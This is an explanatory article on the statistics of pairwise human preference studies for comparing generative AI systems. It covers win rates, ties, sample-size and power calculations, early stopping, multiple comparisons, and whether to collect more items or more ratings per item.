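# Crowdsourced pairwise preference studies of generative AI outputs: how many annotators, how to assign tasks, and how many labels to calibrate an evaluator

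## What a pairwise preference study measures

A pairwise preference study compares two systems that generate text, images or code. Researchers give both systems the same prompt, show a person the two outputs and ask which is better. They repeat this over many prompts, usually with many people, and report how often each system won. Developers run such studies to decide whether a new version of a model improves on the old one. Public leaderboards rank chatbots by the same kind of vote, and researchers use the votes to check automatic evaluators, which are models that predict which output people would prefer.

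Suppose a company has two versions of an assistant, A and B, and can pay for 900 comparisons. If every user compared the two versions on every request, 55% of the comparisons would favour B. The company does not know this figure and wants to learn whether users prefer B.

### From screen to data point

The best-known public form of the task is Arena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns which models they were. The anonymity keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described two more buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", for people who could not choose.

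Each comparison is recorded as one row in a log. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the Arena log, in which a row holds the names of the two models, the vote, a scrambled identifier for the voter, the time, and a few properties of the prompt, such as its language. A prompt with its two outputs is an item, the person who votes is an annotator, and one annotator's answer on one item is a judgment. Without ties, a judgment is coded as 1 for B or 0 for A.

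Why not ask for a mark out of ten? Chiang and colleagues' reason was practical: it is hard to get a large, changing crowd to share one grading rubric. The idea itself is much older. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions does not always prefer the same one, because the excellence he perceives in each fluctuates. Thurstone used this inconsistency as a measuring rod. The more often specimen 1 beats specimen 2, the further apart they stand on a scale of perceived excellence. In his simplest case, where both specimens fluctuate equally, a 55% win rate puts them 0.18 units apart, the unit being the standard deviation of that fluctuation. Versions A and B therefore differ by much less than the ordinary wobble in how good a single answer seems. (The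 Bradley–Terry model, which many leaderboards use to rank systems, also turns win rates into distances.)

Pairwise comparison also avoids the problem that people hold outputs to different standards. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) models a person who labels outputs one at a time as judging each against a personal threshold. Someone who compares two outputs does not need a threshold. Thresholds also seem to change over time. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

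The gain in consistency from pairwise comparison varies between studies. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators either marked the errors in one translation at a time or picked the better of two. Picking took about 60% less time per output, but agreement between translators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.24 for English to German. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference when the same experts both scored and compared the same Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings matched better when they came from comparisons (0.80 against 0.70, on a different scale that also ends at 1). However, comparisons rank outputs but don't set a zero point, so B can beat A by a wide margin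 even when both are poor.

### Four counts

A study described only as "based on 900 human judgments" could have collected one judgment on each of 900 items, three on each of 300, or ten on each of 90. In any of these cases, the judgments might come from hundreds of people or from 30 people who gave 30 each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) treats the number of items, N, and the ratings per item, K, as separate choices within a budget of N × K judgments. N and K do not determine the number of annotators, which is a third choice.

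Published totals can count several judgments for each comparison. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, report 119,890 judgments from 23,404 participants, but each participant answered five questions about the same pair of models, so there were roughly 24,000 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also asked five questions per pair, and their 45,900 judgments come from only 15 experts. On Arena, items hardly ever recur because visitors write their own prompts. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once in the model pairs with the most votes.

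| Study | Items | Ratings per item | Annotators | Judgments reported or implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | about 243,000 | almost always 1 | about 90,000 | about 243,000 |
| Petrova and colleagues | about 24,000 | 1 | 23,404 | 119,890 (five questions per item) |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English, picking the better | 1,885 | 3 | 8 | 5,655 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,836 | 5 | 15 | 45,900 (five questions per item) |

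Even the number of annotators can make a study look more broadly based than it is. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models.

### Win rate, margin and ties

The win rate is the share of judgments that prefer one system over the other. Lee writes p for the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers B on a randomly drawn prompt, and defines the preference margin as δ = p − ½, the distance from an even split. For the company's two versions, p is 0.55 and δ is 0.05.

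Ties complicate this. Thurstone's method did not allow them, but most current interfaces do. Across the whole Arena log, 18.7% of votes were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". The tie rate also depends heavily on the question. In Petrova and colleagues' study, participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for the overall winner and in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety.

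Suppose 396 of the company's 900 judgments favor B, 324 favor A, and 180 are ties. The analyst can drop the ties, which gives B a win rate of 55% (396 of 720). She can count each tie as half a vote for each system, which gives B 54% (486 of 900). Or she can model a tie as a separate outcome, as Petrova and colleagues do. In their model, wins, ties and losses occur in the proportions e^η : ν : e^−η, where η is one system's advantage over the other and ν is how readily people declare a tie on that question.

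Lee drops ties and calls the result a best case, because splitting them shrinks the margins and so appears to raise the number of judgments a study needs. Part of that increase is an artefact, because the calculation overstates how much half-votes vary by treating them like yes-or-no votes. Whether ties are dropped or split affects the reported win rate far more than the strength of the evidence. In the company's data, B's lead is 2.7 times its standard error (the likely size of the chance error, explained below) either way.

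It is less clear what a tie means. In Lee's data, the median tie rate was 11.4% across all well-sampled pairs of models and 21.1% across pairs whose decisive votes split 60 to 40 or closer, which suggests that people call a tie when the systems are close. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that closeness in the models' overall ratings hardly predicted a tie, while very easy prompts and highly objective prompts each raised the chance of one by a little over a third. Both findings may be right, because Lee compared a small set of heavily sampled pairs and Tang and colleagues looked at individual votes across many pairs. Either way, a tie is weak evidence that two systems are equally good, and the number of ties belongs in the results next to the win rate.

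### What the answer is for

B can have a 55% win rate because users split 55 to 45 in its favour on every request, or because everyone prefers B on 55% of requests and A on the rest. Whether the difference matters depends on what the company wants to know.

A study of which version people prefer on average can ignore the difference. It estimates one number, the mean over people and prompts, and can do so with a single rating per item.

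If a study needs a correct label for each item, perhaps to test an automatic evaluator, it matters greatly whether users agree on each item or are split. If users are unanimous, one careful annotator per item is enough. If 55% of users prefer B and 45% prefer A on every item, a majority vote of three annotators will pick A on about 42% of items. Labeling such items correctly takes many ratings per item, and a single label may not be the right goal. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes annotators who hold different but defensible views of the correct answer from annotators who express their view inconsistently. More ratings average out the inconsistency but don't resolve the differences in view.

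The company may also want to know which requests users disagree about and who takes each side. Thurstone warned that his extension from one observer to a group was safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. Splits are common in preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and annotation error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Studying these disagreements requires several ratings of the same item, from people chosen to represent the groups in question.

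Researchers therefore need to choose a study's goal before setting its budget. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes the same point about annotation in general: how labels should be allocated depends on the objective, and matching a distribution of human answers is a different task from recovering one true label.

### Whose preference, on which prompts

A win rate describes the preferences of particular people on particular prompts. Arena's voters are self-selected. Petrova and colleagues instead recruited participants in Britain and the United States by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to census figures. Age affected the results most. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A study of mostly young people could estimate the first ranking precisely and still be wrong about older Britons.

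Instructions also help determine whose preference a study measures. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who answer as the system's designers would from annotators whose answers serve as evidence, for instance about what a community prefers. The instructions for the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 annotators in five countries for their personal opinions and told them to disregard what the company or other people might value. Annotators told to follow a company style guide would instead be judging outputs by the company's preferences.

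Prompts need to be chosen with the same care. Information seeking made up 71.5% of the conversations in Petrova and colleagues' study, so its overall ranking largely reflects that use. Lee warns that margins from curated benchmarks may not carry over to real users' open-ended requests. In the company example, the people are the assistant's regular users and the prompts are the requests they send in an ordinary month. The 55% applies only to those people and requests.

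### What 900 judgments can show

Suppose the company draws 900 requests at random, shows each to a different user, and allows no ties. On average, such a study yields 495 votes for B, but the count varies from study to study depending on which users and requests are sampled. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For B's share of the votes, it is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 900) = 0.0166, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is about 15 votes.

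The company sees only its own result. If that is 495 votes, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 51.7% to 58.3%. The 95% means that if many companies ran such studies and computed their intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate.

If users had no preference overall, one version would still come out ahead by luck, so the company needs a rule for deciding whether B is really preferred. It chooses beforehand how often it will accept declaring a difference when there is none. This rate is called the significance level and is 5% by convention. With 900 judgments, the company then declares a difference only if one version gets at least 480 votes.

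Power is the probability that a study reaches the threshold when a difference of a stated size exists. If the true win rate is 55%, B reaches 480 votes in about 85% of such studies. In the other 15%, the company can't conclude that users prefer B, even though they do. It might count 477 votes for B, a win rate of 53%, with an interval from 49.7% to 56.3%, which includes both an even split and the true rate of 55%. As Lee argues, an inconclusive result is no evidence that two systems are equivalent.

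All these figures assume independent judgments. If 30 users gave 30 answers each, each user's tastes would count 30 times, and the standard error would usually be larger than 1.7 points. The figures also depend heavily on the margin. If only 52% of answers favoured B, a study with the same 900 judgments would detect the preference about 22% of the time.

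## How many judgments are needed to detect a difference

A short formula gives the number of judgments needed for any win rate and any power.

A single judgment has variance p(1 − p), where p is B's true win rate. Near an even split this is about ¼, so the win rate from n independent judgments has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). At the 5% significance level, the company declares a difference when the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. The observed rate also varies around the true one, and in 90% of studies it falls no more than 1.28 standard errors below it. For 90% power, the true win rate must therefore lie 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors above one half:

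δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

Solving for n gives the formula that Lee recommends for planning:

n ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² / (4δ²)

The first z is 1.96 at the 5% significance level, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. At 5% significance and 90% power, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 2.63/δ².

| True win rate | Margin δ | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
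|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,568 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 197 | 263 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 50 | 66 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. With the company's 900 judgments, a 55% win rate is 3 standard errors above 50%. Subtracting 1.96 leaves 1.04, which corresponds to the 85% power given earlier. Another 151 judgments would raise the power to 90%.

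The formula counts only votes for one side or the other. If a fifth of the company's comparisons end in ties, 900 comparisons yield 720 votes, and the power to detect a 55% share of those votes drops to 77%. To collect 1,051 votes, the company would have to pay for about 1,314 comparisons. Like the earlier figures, the formula assumes independent judgments.

### How large real margins are

Lee estimated margins for 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and for 15 pairs on MT-Bench, a curated benchmark with a fixed set of questions. The table gives the number of judgments needed for 90% power.

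| | Arena margin | Judgments | MT-Bench margin | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| Median | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |

In half of the 34 Arena pairs, one model won at least 82% of the decisive votes, and a few dozen judgments would have been enough to detect the difference. But six pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the typical pair among them needed 506 judgments.

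The table doesn't support Lee's argument that curated benchmarks widen margins and so make differences easier to detect, since the MT-Bench margins are smaller at every level. But 15 pairs are too few to establish that curation narrows margins. The 95% interval for the 10th percentile on MT-Bench runs from 0.007 to 0.230, which means detecting a difference could take anywhere from 50 judgments to more than 50,000.

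The argument for curation rests on two other comparisons. In the first, Lee drew repeated subsamples of 50 judgments per pair and measured how many standard errors the win rate was from one half. The median was 3.87 on Arena and 6.56 on MT-Bench. This analysis and the table don't seem to use the same data, because a distance of 6.56 standard errors with 50 judgments requires a margin of about 0.34, well above the table's MT-Bench median of 0.285. The Arena pairs probably differ too. If every pair contributed the same number of subsamples, this comparison covered about 146 Arena pairs instead of 34.

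The second comparison used pairs of models that appear in both sources. Lee computed a win rate for each prompt and found that these rates varied about 1.5 times as much on Arena as on MT-Bench (median variances of 0.102 and 0.066). Part of this gap comes from the number of votes per prompt. Arena prompts almost never repeat, so the win rate on a prompt is almost always a single vote, 0 or 1, and contains all the disagreement among annotators. MT-Bench has several judgments per question, which average some of that disagreement out. If users split 55 to 45 on every prompt, the win rates would have a variance of about 0.25 with one vote per prompt and 0.05 with five, even though the prompts do not differ. Adding the variance within questions that Lee reports for MT-Bench (0.015) back to the MT-Bench figure lowers the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.3.

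Variation between prompts doesn't by itself raise the number of judgments needed. When each judgment comes from a new, randomly drawn prompt and a new annotator, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the win rate, however much preferences differ from prompt to prompt. A curated set helps only if it moves the win rate further from one half. It may well do so if its makers choose questions on which models differ, but showing this would require comparing the same pairs of models on curated and uncurated prompts, with the same number of judgments per prompt. The wider margin would also apply to the curated questions, which may not be the ones the company cares about.

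Close comparisons also occur outside chat. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of votes on generated images, Lee found margins of 0.10 or less in 14.2% of 5,016 comparisons. In BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code that the models write, 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) were that close. These shares are rough because a comparison needed only ten decisive votes to be included, and ten votes between two equally good systems will split 7 to 3 or wider about a third of the time. The Pick-a-Pic figure also describes single prompts, whereas the others describe pairs of models across many prompts. Lee estimates that close comparisons typically need about 1,600 judgments for images and 1,364 for code. The formula gives about 1,300 and 1,100 for the margins reported.

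### Pilot, or smallest difference worth detecting

Since margins vary this much, it seems sensible to measure the margin first. Lee advises running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments, then putting the estimated margin into the formula. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, so the margin is 0.06 and the formula gives a study size of 731 judgments.

But the standard error of a win rate from 50 judgments is 0.07, which is larger than the margin being estimated. The 95% interval in the example runs from 42% to 70%. If one voter had switched from B to A, the rule would have required 1,644 judgments, and if one had switched from A to B, it would have required 411.

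The company would do no better. If B's true win rate is 55%, B would get half the votes or fewer in about 28% of 50-judgment pilots. In about 31% of pilots, the estimated margin would be 0.10 or more in either direction, so the rule would give a sample size of at most 263 judgments. A study with 263 judgments has only a 37% chance of detecting the true difference.

Lee defends early estimates by reporting that margins from the first 50 judgments correlated at 0.93 with final margins across pairs. This is plausible because the pairs ranged from near-ties to very large wins, which 50 judgments are enough to distinguish. But 50 judgments are too few to distinguish a margin of 0.03 from one of 0.08, and the company would need roughly 2,900 judgments to detect the smaller margin and 410 to detect the larger. A pilot is still worth running to find out how often people declare ties, how long the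 task takes and whether one version is far ahead.

The alternative is to decide in advance which difference would matter. If replacing A is troublesome and the company would do it only for a win rate of 55% or more, it needs 1,051 votes, whatever a pilot shows. If it would switch for 52%, it needs 6,568, and if it can't afford them it knows this before spending anything. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this calculation when they tested whether language models that grade medical answers favour their own. They chose a 65% win rate as the effect to detect with 90% power, and arrived at about 114 observations. (The formula gives 117.)

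The pilot rule works if a small sample can estimate the margin well. This is true when the margin is large, but then planning hardly matters. Fixing the smallest difference to detect works if the people commissioning the study can say how large a difference they would act on. They often find this hard, but even a rough answer is a better basis for planning than a pilot-based sample size that one vote can double.

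When the budget is fixed, the same formula gives the margin the study can detect with 90% power, about 1.62/√n. For 900 judgments this is 0.054, or a win rate of 55.4%. Lee recommends reporting the detectable margin next to the win rate so readers can see what the study could have missed.

### Why fifty examples sometimes suffice

An older study, *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024), is more encouraging than these numbers. The researchers concluded that 50 articles are enough to establish which of two models people prefer. Professional proofreaders ranked news summaries written by GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM for 100 articles from each of three collections. The researchers then drew 1,000 smaller test sets from each group of 100 articles and checked whether the winner changed. It never changed in test sets of 50 articles.

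Wide margins explain most of this. In six of the nine overall comparisons, the winner took at least 79% of the votes. At 79%, the formula requires 32 judgments, so 50 were more than enough.

The conclusion doesn't extend to close pairs such as StableLM and FlanT5, where StableLM won 54% to 46% on one collection. Detecting a true win rate of 54% takes about 1,640 judgments. If the 100 articles are treated as independent judgments, the 95% interval for that result runs from 44% to 64%, so even the full set was too small to establish which model was better. Shaib and colleagues also drew their smaller test sets from those same 100 articles. Their comparison therefore measures how well part of the sample agrees with the whole, but a user needs to know whether a fresh set of articles would give the same winner.

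When the proofreaders imagined they were monitoring the news for important world events, the preference in this pair flipped to 53% for FlanT5. Chance is as good an explanation for this flip as the task, which is the explanation Shaib and colleagues give.

### Showing that two systems are about equally good

An inconclusive result may only mean that the study was too small. To show that the difference is small, the company needs an equivalence test. It chooses a range of win rates that it would treat as equivalent, say 45% to 55%, and then tries to reject the possibility that the true win rate lies outside that range.

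The company computes a 90% confidence interval and declares equivalence if the whole interval fits inside the range. The interval is 90% because it tests each limit separately at the 5% level, and the true rate can lie beyond only one of them. With 900 judgments the interval extends 2.7 points either way, so B must receive between 430 and 470 votes. If users have no preference, about 83% of studies will meet this condition. Raising that share to 90% takes 1,082 judgments, and a narrower range of 48% to 52% takes 6,764. Showing that two systems are nearly equal takes about as many judgments as detecting a difference of the same size, which is 1,051 for a 55% win rate.

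A study can fail both the test for a difference and the test for equivalence, or pass both. The 477 votes out of 900 that were too few to declare a difference don't show equivalence either, because the 90% interval reaches 55.7%, which is more than the 5 points from an even split that the company decided to ignore. If B gets 52% of 10,000 votes, users do prefer B, and the preference is also well within those 5 points.

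Leaderboards often use a looser notion of a tie. LMArena, as Arena called itself for a time, computes a range of plausible ranks for each model and treats two models as tied when their ranges overlap. Models with few votes have wide ranges, which overlap easily, so a lack of data is enough to produce a tie.

### Looking at the results early

Judgments usually arrive over days or weeks. Checking the results during that time and stopping once they are significant raises the rate of false positives, because each check is another chance for a difference to appear significant by luck. If the company tests at the 5% level after every 180 judgments and stops at the first significant result, it will declare a difference in about 14% of studies in which none exists.

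Checking the results more often makes false findings more likely. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on a benchmark and examined the ranking 200 times as scores came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the runs.

One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and demand stronger evidence at each. The statistician Stuart Pocock published a rule in 1977 that requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors, instead of 1.96, at each of five equally spaced looks. For 90% power at a 55% win rate, the company would have to plan for about 1,270 judgments instead of 1,051. If the true win rate is 55%, it would stop after about 720 on average. If users have no preference, nearly every study would run to the full 1,270.

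Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's rule to 1,000 pairs of vision-language models. When two models' benchmark scores differed by more than 2 points, the rule usually saved at least 60% of the test examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed the whole benchmark. The researchers saved more on close pairs by also stopping once a difference lay within an equivalence range of 2 points, and they suggest stopping early when a useful difference has become unlikely. The answers were graded automatically, so the percentages won't carry over to human votes, but the pattern should. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, also warns that comparing close models may take almost the full test set.

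Newer methods let the company check the results after every judgment. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) bases such a method for human preference votes on a fair bet. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on B before each judgment. With a bet suited to a 55% win rate, the gambler's money grows by 10% after a vote for B and shrinks by 10% after a vote for A. If users have no preference, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40. A second gambler bets on A in the same way. The company stops when either gambler holds 40 units, and its chance of a false alarm is at most 5% no matter how often it checks.

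If B's true win rate is 55% and the bets suit that rate, this takes about 740 judgments on average. The length varies widely, and roughly one study in five would still be running after 1,051 judgments, the number a fixed-size study needs to detect the difference 90% of the time. The company also doesn't know the right bet beforehand, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues adjust it as votes come in, which requires some extra judgments. They also give a warning that applies to pilot votes, which may help set up the procedure but which the company can't simply count again as new evidence.

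For a single comparison with a firm budget, a fixed number of judgments is simplest and has the best chance of detecting a small difference. Early stopping is useful when one version could plausibly win by a large margin, or when the company will look at the results before the study ends anyway. It still needs a maximum number of judgments, because if the two versions are equally good, the gamblers may never reach the 40 units needed to stop.

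### Comparing many systems

A company that compares ten versions has 45 pairs to test. If all ten are equally good and each pair has its own judgments, testing every pair at the 5% level produces about two false differences on average, and at least one in about 90% of studies. False differences also become more likely when a study of two versions asks many questions or reports results for many groups of users.

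The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 45 tests, each pair's win rate must be 3.26 standard errors from 50% instead of 1.96, and the number of judgments for 90% power at a 55% win rate rises from 1,051 to about 2,060 per pair. The company can avoid much of this increase by naming one main comparison before it starts and treating the rest as exploratory. If it only wants to know whether any of nine new versions beats the current one, it needs to correct for nine tests instead of 45.

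SERPANT, a method from *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026), combines this correction with continuous monitoring. It limits the chance of making even one false claim about any pair, however often the results are checked. This protection requires many votes. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave SERPANT as many Arena votes as their own method needed to produce a full ranking, it could not determine which model was better in any pair.

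Their own method uses fewer votes partly because it sorts the models instead of comparing every pair, and partly because it tolerates more errors on pairs that need many votes to separate. In three datasets, it produced rankings using 7% to 22% of the available votes. With a constant 5% error rate for each comparison, the sorting methods used about 12% to 30%. Either way, the result is a complete order, even for pairs where the votes give hardly any evidence.

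Much of such an order can be guesswork, as one of the datasets shows. It has about 78 votes per pair, which gives 90% power only when the stronger model wins at least about 68% of the time. Among ten of its models, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found a significant difference in 22 of the 45 pairs, without correcting for the number of tests. Their ranking reversed the order of 10 pairs compared with the full set of votes, and the full set showed no significant difference in 9 of those 10.

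## More items or more ratings per item

The sample-size formula gives the number of judgments but not the number of items they should cover. The company could show 900 requests to one user each, or 300 requests to three users each. For estimating the win rate, the second plan wastes part of the budget, although it yields a majority opinion on every request.

### Two sources of chance error

Let pᵢ be the share of users who would prefer B on request i. The average of pᵢ over all requests is the true win rate p, here 55%. A study's estimate can differ from p because its requests happen to suit one version, or because the users who judge a request happen to prefer one version more often than users in general do.

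The between-item variance, τ², measures how much pᵢ differs from request to request. The within-item variance, σ², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance of a single vote on a given request. They add up to the variance of one judgment on a random request:

τ² + σ² = (mean of pᵢ² − p²) + (p − mean of pᵢ²) = p(1 − p)

When K users judge a request, the average of their votes varies around pᵢ with variance σ²/K. Across requests, these averages have variance τ² + σ²/K, and the mean over N requests has variance

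τ²/N + σ²/(NK)

The first term depends only on the number of items, N, and the second only on the total number of judgments, NK. With a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item means using fewer items, which increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose τ² is 0.05, as it would be if 77% of users preferred B on half the requests and 33% did on the other half. The variance of one judgment is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so σ² is 0.1975. With 900 requests and one rating each, the standard error is 0.0166 and the power is 85%. With 300 requests and three ratings each, the standard error rises to √(0.05/300 + 0.1975/900) = 0.0196 and the power drops to about 72%. To reach 0.0166 with 300 requests, the company would need about six ratings per request, or 1,800 judgments.

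### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The loss depends on how alike the judgments of one item are. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the part of a judgment's variance that comes from the item:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Replacing τ² with ρp(1 − p) and σ² with (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) turns the variance of the win rate into

p(1 − p)/(NK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance of NK independent judgments. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which shared items inflate that variance. The effective sample size is the number of judgments divided by the design effect.

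In the company's case, ρ is 0.05/0.2475, or 0.20. Two users who judge the same request would agree 60.5% of the time, compared with 50.5% for users who judge different requests. Even this weak similarity produces a design effect of 1.40 with three ratings per item, so 900 judgments are equivalent to 641 independent ones.

| Items | Ratings per item | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error | Power |
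|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 1.00 | 900 | 0.0166 | 85% |
| 450 | 2 | 1.20 | 749 | 0.0182 | 79% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.40 | 641 | 0.0196 | 72% |
| 180 | 5 | 1.81 | 498 | 0.0223 | 61% |
| 90 | 10 | 2.82 | 319 | 0.0278 | 43% |

If users split 55 to 45 on every request, ρ is 0 and the allocation makes no difference. If they are unanimous on every request, ρ is 1, the second and third ratings only repeat the first, and 300 requests with three ratings each have 41% power. When each request gets its own random draw of users, ρ cannot be negative, so collecting several ratings per request never gives a better estimate than spreading the same number of judgments over more requests.

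Arena data can't show whether a ρ of 0.20 is realistic. Lee found that allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors there, but with one vote per prompt the design effect is 1 whatever ρ is. MT-Bench is more informative. Lee found a variance of 0.066 between its questions, and 0.05 to 0.06 of that probably remains after allowing for the small number of judgments on each, so a τ² of 0.05 is plausible. But the MT-Bench pairs have wide margins, so the total variance of a judgment is only about 0.1, which puts ρ somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. If close pairs had a ρ of 0.6, the plan with three ratings per request would have 53% power instead of 72%.

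The number of judgments that share something, such as a request or an annotator, matters as much as ρ. Lee also worked out a worst case in which all the judgments in a study belong to one such group. In that case, a ρ of only 0.001 makes a 55% win rate impossible to detect with 90% power, because the judgments can never carry more information than 1/ρ = 1,000 independent ones, and the test needs 1,051. Three ratings of one request form a much smaller group than the hundreds of judgments one annotator may give.

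Repeated ratings also produce extra false positives if the analysis treats them as independent. If the company collects three ratings on each of 300 requests and treats them as 900 independent judgments, it will declare a difference in about 10% of studies where none exists, instead of 5%. With ten ratings on each of 90 requests, the rate is about 24%. The company can avoid this by averaging the votes on each request and computing the standard error from the spread of those averages.

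### Evidence for one rating per item

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this choice on real ratings of machine translation. Fifteen systems had translated 181 English documents into German, and 13 had translated them into Chinese, counting one human translator in each group as a system. For each document, three professional translators from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese marked the errors in every version, and a weighting scheme turned the errors into scores.

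Nobody knows the true ranking of the systems, so the researchers asked how often a study design gives the same ranking when repeated. Their measure, the stable ranking probability, is the share of pairs of studies with the same design in which the second study preserves the direction of every significant difference found in the first. If the first finds system A significantly better than system B, the second must also rank A above B, though the difference need not be significant again.

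The researchers simulated studies by drawing ratings from their data. In some studies, one translator rated each document. In others, two translators rated each document, but there were half as many documents, so the total number of ratings was the same. The researchers drew a new set of documents for every study. If they had used a fixed set, two double-rated studies would have shared more ratings than two single-rated ones, and would have looked more stable for that reason alone. In both languages, rankings were more stable with one rating per document.

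The translators' disagreements help explain why. On a single document, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents they shared, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.85. One translator's ranking based on one document is unreliable, but much of the error averages out over many documents.

These were professionals who marked errors in one translation at a time, and the experiment compared only one rating with two. Riley and colleagues caution that the advice may not carry over to untrained raters, because the best choice depends on whether raters or documents contribute more noise. For an average over items, the variance formula gives a more general answer. Noisier annotators raise σ², but σ² is divided by NK under either plan. Noise therefore makes repeated ratings less wasteful without ever making them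 the better buy. The untested step from error marking to preferences matters less for the same reason, since a win rate is an average too. (Stability is also no proof of accuracy, because a biased design can return the same wrong ranking every time.)

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a related result for comparing two classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. An automatic evaluator that picks the better of two outputs is a classifier, and a tester scores it by how often it matches the human label. If each label is correct with probability q, label errors shrink the measured gap between two classifiers to (2q − 1) times the true gap. Using a majority vote of three labels per item increases the measured gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Using the same labels on three times as many items, with one label each, reduces the chance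 error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so it distinguishes the two classifiers better than the majority vote does.

This is only a sketch of the argument. The full theorem covers any odd number of labels per item and holds when the budget is large enough. A computer search over nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and accuracies found no exception. The proof assumes that label errors don't systematically favour the worse classifier and that additional items are cheap. It also concerns only which classifier is better, not how accurate each one is. If a classifier and its labels are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, they will agree on 68% of items, and labelling more items once each will not bring that figure closer to 80%.

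### Evidence for many ratings per item

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, by Christopher Homan and colleagues, gives nearly the opposite advice. It concludes that five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common metrics, and that collecting as many as 100 per item on a fixed budget can make a comparison more reliable.

No public dataset has that many ratings on enough items, so the researchers built a simulator. They fitted it to seven datasets in which people had rated tweets, comments and dialogues for offensiveness, hate or abuse, or had reviewed products. For each simulated item, the program draws an average rating and a spread. It then draws K human ratings and K model A ratings from that same distribution, so A imitates people perfectly. Model B's average is off by a random amount, up or down, within a limit the researchers set. The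 researchers wanted to know how many ratings it takes to show that A is closer to the humans than B is.

They measured closeness in several ways and reported three for every dataset: the error against the mean human rating, the distance between the full distributions of human and model ratings, and "Wins", the share of items on which A's average is closer than B's to the human average. With B off by at most 0.1, the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant difference in error ranged from 2,000 for toxic comments (100 on each of 20 comments) to 100,000 for tweets about Brexit. In six of the seven datasets, 100 ratings per item worked best, but 100 was also the highest number in those results.

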